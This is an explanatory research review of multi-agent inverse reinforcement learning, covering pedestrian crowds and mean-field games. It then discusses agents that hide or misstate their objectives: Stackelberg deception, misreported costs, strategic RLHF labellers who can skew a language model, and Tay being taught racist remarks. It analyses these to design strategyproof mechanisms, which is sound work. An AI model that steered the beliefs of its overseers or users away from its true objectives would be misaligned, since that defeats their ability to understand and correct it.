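Some people in a crowd care more than others about keeping their distance, and single-agent IRL misses this difference if it learns one reward function for everyone. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each pedestrian separate weights for reaching the goal, avoiding others and saving effort. Its algorithm repeatedly solves the game and adjusts the weights to bring the resulting paths closer to the recorded ones, much as the maximum likelihood method for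 dynamic games does, but it adjusts one person's weights at a time.

Nobody has an exact model of how people move on foot, so Chandra and colleagues assumed that pedestrians walk at constant velocity. But people who walk in straight lines reveal very little about how quickly their costs would rise if they strayed, and the algorithm needs this information to calculate how random their choices are. Chandra and colleagues made the calculation possible by adding an adjustment, chosen by trial, to the matrix that describes the randomness. They do not know how much it changes the modelled behaviour. Since the frequency of mistakes is part of the evidence about a reward, the adjustment could also distort the inferred weights.

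They recorded pedestrians at a busy university crossing and kept 20 paths, five in each direction. They then combined paths from three directions at a time to create 500 scenes with three people each. The people in a scene did not necessarily cross at the same time, so it is unclear how much they were reacting to one another.

On these scenes, the predicted positions were wrong by 0.26 metres on average and 0.60 metres at the end of the path. Single-agent IRL had errors of 0.40 and 0.80 metres, and the best of the trajectory-prediction networks had an average error of 0.29 metres. The paper's abstract claims a more than twofold improvement over single-agent IRL on this dataset, but the average error was 35% lower and the final error 25% lower. Averaged over all six datasets in the comparison, the improvement was more than twofold (0.23 metres against 0.50).

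Nobody knows the pedestrians' true weights, so the experiment cannot show whether the inferred ones are right.

### Replacing the others with their average

A *mean-field game* describes a population so large that no individual affects it noticeably. Each agent responds to the mean field μ, which gives the share of the population in each state. The reward becomes r(s, a, μ), and an equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

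- The policy π is a best response to μ.
- If everyone follows π, the population reproduces μ.

In the simplest case μ stays constant, and the second condition is:

μ(s′) = Σ μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a, and P is the probability of moving to s′. An observer can estimate μ by counting how many agents are in each state. With μ fixed, inferring the reward is a single-agent problem whose size does not depend on the number of agents.

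Yang and colleagues published the first method of this kind in 2018, treating the whole population as one decision-maker. In *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that this is valid only if all the agents cooperate fully, and that otherwise the inferred rewards can be biased.

The following invented example shows the bias. Many herders share a pasture, and each chooses a herd of size a to maximise:

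a(1 − cm) − a²/2

Here m is the average herd size and c measures how much crowding hurts. Suppose c = 1. A selfish herder takes m as given and chooses a = 1 − m. All the herders do the same, so m = 0.5. A fully cooperative group would choose m = 1/(1 + 2c). An observer who sees m = 0.5 and assumes cooperation therefore infers that c = 0.5, half its true value. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by inferring the reward from individual behaviour.

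The herders might also be partly altruistic. If each gives weight w to the harm she causes the others, the average herd is 1/(1 + c(1 + w)). Selfish herders (w = 0) with c = 1 and perfectly altruistic herders (w = 1) with c = 0.5 behave identically, so an observer can't tell from herd size alone whether the herders are altruistic or crowding is more harmful.

Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, solve a similar problem by using more detailed behaviour. They infer a population's altruism and its cost of labour, in a model where each agent's effort depends on its own state x, such as its wealth, and on time t:

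effort = g(t) x + h(t)

The response to the agent's own state, g, depends on the cost of labour but not on altruism. The observer can therefore calculate the cost of labour from g, and then altruism from h. This works only if the observer knows how effort changes the state and what costs the regulator imposes. It also fails if the population's average state is always zero, because altruism then has no effect on behaviour. In experiments, the method recovered both quantities accurately from noisy observations. However, it assumes that everyone has the same altruism and cost of labour.

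An observer who sees only the population's average and spread learns less. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, prove that different costs can produce the same trajectories. For example, if east-west and north-south movement don't affect each other, doubling every cost in one direction leaves the trajectories unchanged, so the observer cannot tell which direction matters more to people. Their method finds costs that reproduce the observations, but these may not be the true costs.

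By contrast, *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (2025) proves that the running cost is unique in another class of games. The theorem requires measurements for every admissible starting distribution and every admissible cost at the end of the game, which nobody could collect by watching a real crowd.

### What the average leaves out

The latest methods allow more flexible rewards but still rely on a single reward function for the whole population. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) recovers an individual reward that explains an observed equilibrium. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend this approach to agents who care about their long-run average reward. They assume the observer knows μ and the long-run average of each feature relevant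 to the reward. Their method selects the most random policy that matches these averages. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the selected policies closely matched the true ones.

Matching the policy does not identify the reward. If μ never changes, the observer also never sees how people respond to a different crowd. Someone who visits a half-full bar every other night may dislike crowds or may not care much for the bar, and these explanations predict different behavior when the bar is empty.

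A single reward also can't represent differences between people, such as taxi drivers who prefer different kinds of trip. To capture these differences, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, give each recorded path a hidden type. One network infers the type from the path, and another takes the type as an input and learns a reward. Because the reward network could make no use of the type, training also favours rewards that lead different types to behave in recognisably different ways.

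On three simulated tasks with mixed rewards, this method came closer to the true policies than two methods that assume identical agents. Chen, Lin and colleagues then applied it to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, assuming two types of driver. The new policies raised average profits by 2.3–3.4% but reduced the number of passengers served by 0.4–0.7%. This result does not show that the inferred types were correct, because they calculated the profits with a function the method had learned, and nobody knew the drivers' real preferences.

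The method also treats each type as a separate population with its own mean field. Drivers of one type respond only to others of the same type, although in a real city both types compete for the same passengers.

Mean-field methods avoid the problem of mutual inference by modeling a population in which it hardly matters. Each agent needs to predict how the population behaves, but not what any particular agent wants or believes. It also has no reason to teach or mislead the others, since it can't change the population's behavior by itself.

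## When agents gain by hiding or misstating their objectives

An ordinary driver meets the same second driver at a junction every morning. Her payoff is 1.5 if he expects her to go, because he then yields, and 0.5 if he expects her to yield, because he then goes. She would therefore like him to think she is aggressive, since an aggressive driver does better by going whatever the other car does. If he infers her objective from her driving, she has a reason to drive differently than she would if he did not.

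When she feigns aggression and both cars go, she gets 0 instead of the 0.5 she would get by yielding, so she loses 0.5 each time. She gains 1 on each later morning that he yields. If convincing him takes five mornings, she loses 2.5, so the deception is worthwhile only if he then yields on at least three mornings. In general, an agent that loses d in each of n rounds of false demonstration must gain more than nd later for the deception to be worthwhile. If a collision were worth −20 instead of 0, she would lose 102.5 over the same five mornings, and he would have to yield at least 103 times.

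The neighbours in the garden example have no such motive, because each can work her ideal number of hours whatever the other does.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The first driver could also put a sticker on her car that reads "I never yield". Economists call a free message that nobody can check *cheap talk*. An ordinary driver gains as much from the sticker as an aggressive one, so the second driver should ignore it. Cheap talk is useful when both sides want the same thing, as when two people carrying a table tell each other where to go.

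A *costly signal* can be convincing even when interests conflict, if sending it is worse for a liar than for an honest sender. If the other car goes, going too lowers an ordinary driver's payoff by 0.5 but raises an aggressive driver's from 0.5 to 0.8. The signal separates the two types only if an ordinary driver expects to gain less than 0.5 from being mistaken for an aggressive one. If she expects to gain more, she will imitate the aggressive driver.

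### Imitating someone else

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes how a follower who knows that the leader is learning his payoffs can consistently act as if he had different ones. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that fits a shop and its customer. The shop announces how often it will charge full price, and the customer decides whether to buy before seeing the price. The shop earns 1 from a full-price sale and nothing otherwise. The customer gets 0 from buying at full price, 1 at the low price and 0.1 from going elsewhere.

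A shop that knew the customer's true payoffs would charge full price 90% of the time, leaving him with 0.1. If he acts as though going elsewhere were worth 1, the shop has to charge the low price every time to keep him. He then gets 1 and the shop earns nothing. Asking him more questions would not expose him, because all his answers fit the false payoffs.

Birmpas and colleagues proved that a follower can find the most profitable false payoffs in polynomial time. The leader still gets at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee against the worst possible response. She may get more if the outcome that suits the follower best also suits her. The shop gets only its maximin value, which is zero.

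Agents can also fool an outside observer. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary uses IRL to try to identify the most important agent in a group that includes decoys. The adversary always succeeded when the agents behaved normally, but picked a decoy once the agents gave enough weight to deception.

When everyone misleads everyone else, they can all end up worse off. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers two firms that sell the same product. Each firm enters its production cost into a software agent, which learns how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is 0.5 per unit.

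| Costs entered | Output, firm 1 | Output, firm 2 | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Firm 1 enters 0.375, firm 2 enters 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both enter 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces too much, which leads firm 2's agent to cut back. In the equilibrium between the two users, both enter 0.4 and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest.

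### Several people teaching one robot

In the two-player assistance game, the human has no reason to lie because she and the robot share a payoff. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the game to N humans with different reward functions. Each human first demonstrates what she wants. The robot then infers everyone's rewards and acts to maximise their sum. If she gives n demonstrations, human h receives in total:

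U_h = n × (her reward from one demonstration) + (her reward from what the robot does)

The robot maximizes the sum of the humans' utilities, while each human h wants to maximize only her own, U_h, so a human may gain by exaggerating. A common IRL method pools the demonstrations and looks for a reward whose behaviour matches their average features. Suppose two housemates teach a gardening robot this way. The first spends 2 hours weeding, and the second wants the robot to spend 6. If the second demonstrates 6 hours, the robot will weed for only 4, so she has to demonstrate 10 to get 6. With N humans, she gets her target by demonstrating N times that target minus the total of the others' demonstrations.

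Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a small grid with three kinds of feature, of which the second human valued two. When the first human wanted one of those two, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first human wanted the third feature, the second did better by taking a path she would not otherwise have chosen.

Results on voting by the philosopher Allan Gibbard leave few inference rules that nobody could exploit. His theorems cover any procedure that turns several people's choices into one outcome, including procedures where people give demonstrations instead of casting ballots. A procedure is *straightforward* if each person has a choice that is best whatever the others do. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a straightforward procedure without randomness must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. Randomising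 does not help much, because the procedure must then be a lottery over rules that allow only two outcomes and rules in which one person chooses.

When three people vote on three options, a voter can gain by misstating her preference. The option with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If one of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins, and she gets 0.4.

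### Making a lie expensive

The same voter might decide differently if she had to carry out the option she voted for. By demonstrating her second choice, she would lose 0.1 and gain only 0.07. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, calculate what share of voters could gain from lying in some situation, assuming that every way of dividing one unit of value among the three options is equally likely. The share is a third when voters only announce a vote, and a ninth when they demonstrate it once and the robot acts once.

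More demonstrations reduce the incentive further. In one proposed mechanism, each person operates the robot for T rounds and keeps the rewards. The robot counts each person's most frequent choice as her vote, then carries out the winning option once. Suppose someone values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A false choice costs her at least 0.2 per round, and she has to lie in at least half the rounds to change her vote. With T = 7, that means at least four false choices at a total cost of 0.8. The robot's single action is worth at most 0.6 to her, so lying cannot pay. The general condition is:

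T > 2 × (largest possible reward) / (smallest gap between a person's best and next-best options)

The condition depends on how many times the robot will carry out the winning option. If it were to do so 1,000 times, the same bound would require more than 6,000 rounds of demonstrations per person.

The later paper calls a procedure *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own work. If the reward from a demonstration is multiplied by a weight β, then β > M/γ is sufficient for honesty, where M is the largest reward for one step and γ is the smallest loss from a worse step. For longer tasks, M and γ must be measured over the whole task, because one small lie can change everything the robot does afterwards. In the grid simulation, the strategic human became honest when β was above about 100, and total reward rose. Fickinger and colleagues contrast this with Tay, a Microsoft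 chatbot that users taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences.

Honest demonstrations can still leave out what the robot needs to know. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. A second mechanism therefore asks for a ranking:

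1. In each round, every person chooses an option. The robot carries it out only if that person has not chosen it before.
2. An option scores 1 for each person who chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on.
3. After each round there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks an option at random. Over the whole procedure, this happens half the time.
4. Otherwise, the robot picks an option with probability proportional to its score.

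People who prefer rewards sooner will choose their favourites first. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with A options, the best possible total reward exceeds the expected total by at most a factor that grows like √(A log A), but they do not test the mechanism.

### When feedback costs nothing

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs. A labeller faces no direct penalty for a false comparison, so β is effectively zero. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. With k labellers,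 any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best total reward in the worst case.

One proposed method takes the median of the labellers' inferred preferences for each feature and makes a cautious allowance for estimation error. If five people want values of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the median is 5, and the last person gains nothing by asking for 100 instead of 9. The method requires that the system can adjust every feature independently. The possible gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller. To approach the best policy, the method also needs many labellers, and n must grow faster than the square of their number.

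Noisy choices reveal how strongly a labeller prefers one option to another, which also lets the labeller exaggerate that preference. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule as the randomness in labellers' choices goes to zero. Without that randomness, labellers can misstate which option they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

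### Agents that want to be understood

Agents can also change their behaviour to make their objectives clearer. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, study a game in which one agent has a private objective θ and the others are learning it. The others' objectives are known. The informed agent minimises:

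ρ₁ × (cost of its own task) + ρ₂ × Σ (θ̂_j − θ)²

The sum runs over the other agents, and θ̂_j is agent j's estimate. The informed agent treats these estimates as part of the state, like the positions of the cars, and plans how its actions will change them. N-PACE's signalling term accounts for only the next update to the estimates, whereas this method accounts for every update.

When motion is linear and costs are quadratic, Li and colleagues give conditions under which the informed agent can reduce the others' errors by at least a fixed proportion at every step. If that proportion were 30%, less than 3% of the error would remain after ten steps.

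An agent with ρ₂ set to zero cares only about its own task. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this agent does strictly better than it would if everyone had known its objective from the start. It can gain by moving the others' estimates of its objective away from the truth. The ordinary driver at the junction could use the same method to seem aggressive.

They tested the method in four settings:

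- Two robot arms had to lift a pot by opposite handles. The informed arm exaggerated its movement towards one handle, and the other arm learned its goal faster. This also worked on real robots.
- A simulated pilot changed the landing site halfway through a flight. The autopilot's estimate quickly moved to the new site, although the pilot's policy had not anticipated the change.
- A simulated driver guided two self-driving cars to a lane they did not know. The driver's cost was lower than with a method that ignored the cars' learning, whichever lane was the target.
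- A simulated human and a robot carried a table that had to be turned to an angle only the human knew. With ρ₂ = 0, the human taught the robot when the table was far from that angle. When it was already close, the robot learned more slowly than with the method that ignored its learning, because teaching it was not worth the effort.

The method assumes that the informed agent knows the other agents' initial estimates and how they update those estimates. The others never consider that the informed agent might be steering their beliefs.

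### A mediator who pays for information

An observer may never learn some preferences by watching alone. A viewer who always picks the thriller does not show how much she would enjoy the comedy. A mediator can find out by paying her to choose it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, showed that payments can reveal the preferences of any no-regret players. Their mediator repeatedly lowers the payment for whatever the player has been choosing, until the average payments cancel out the player's preferences.

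*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a faster method that tests particular payments. Suppose the thriller is worth 0.4 more to the viewer than the comedy, and the mediator knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1. The mediator offers 0.25 for choosing the comedy in one series of 256 rounds and 0.75 in another. In the second series, the viewer is 0.35 worse off each time she chooses the thriller instead of the comedy. If her total regret over the 256 rounds is at most 16, she can choose the thriller at most 45 times, so she picks the comedy at least 82% of the time. The mediator can conclude that the difference is below about 0.83.

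The other series may be inconclusive, because a loss of 0.15 per round is too small to force a clear choice. At least one of the two payments always produces a clear result, so the range shrinks by at least a sixth. The mediator then repeats the test with new payments and more rounds.

With several players, the mediator also pays the others to play chosen actions while it tests one player. If two players have four actions each, then, ignoring constants, the bound on the number of rounds is 128/ε² for an error of ε, compared with about 151 million/ε² for the earlier method.

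These tests work only if players start afresh in each one, because a player who has already done better than any fixed action can behave arbitrarily for a while and still have no regret overall. The mediator therefore labels each test as a new context, and Yorulmaz and Başar assume that players learn separately in each context.

The tests show how much a player prefers one of its own actions to another, given what the others do, but they cannot show how much it benefits from the others' actions. At the junction, a mediator could learn when a driver would rather go than yield, but not how much she wants the other driver to yield. The mediator therefore could not calculate which outcome has the highest total reward, which the robot in a multi-principal assistance game needs to know.

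Yorulmaz and Başar also show how a mediator with its own goal can recommend actions, pay players for following them, and improve the recommendations as its estimates improve. Over T rounds, the shortfall from the mediator's best equilibrium shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), and the average payment as T^(−1/8). Halving the bound on the average payment takes about 256 times as many rounds. In a simulated stag hunt, players soon followed the recommendations, which gradually moved towards both players hunting stag. The mediator's goal was the average of the players' rewards, which the researchers had given it in advance. In a simplified two-player poker game, disobedience, payments and the shortfall all fell over 50,000 rounds. The players in both tests were no-regret programs that did not try to mislead the mediator.

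### Guarantees against agents who know the method

Guarantees that already allow for strategic behaviour still hold when agents misrepresent their objectives. These include the conditions under which false demonstrations lose an agent more than they gain, the median method's limit on the gain from lying, and the leader's guarantee of its maximin value. Guarantees fail if they assume that people follow a particular rule of behaviour. For example, an ordinary driver who always drives like an aggressive one will mislead a Bayesian observer or an N-PACE partner, however long they watch.

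The mediator's guarantee depends on what the player is trying to achieve. The viewer could pretend to dislike the comedy by refusing it even when it pays 0.75. Over 256 rounds, she would lose about 90, far more than the regret of 16 that the guarantee allows. The guarantee would then not apply to her, and she would benefit from the lie if it gained her more than 90 later. She could also let a no-regret program choose for her and give it false preferences, as the firms in Kolumbus and Nisan's example do. The program would meet the guarantee's regret condition, and the mediator would accurately learn the false preferences.

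*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) proposes that a learner react slowly to make lying less attractive. Suppose a lie lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 now and raises it by 1 in every round after the learner reacts. If the agent values each round at 90% of the one before, a delay of 44 rounds is enough to make the lie not worthwhile, but at 99% the delay has to be 688 rounds.
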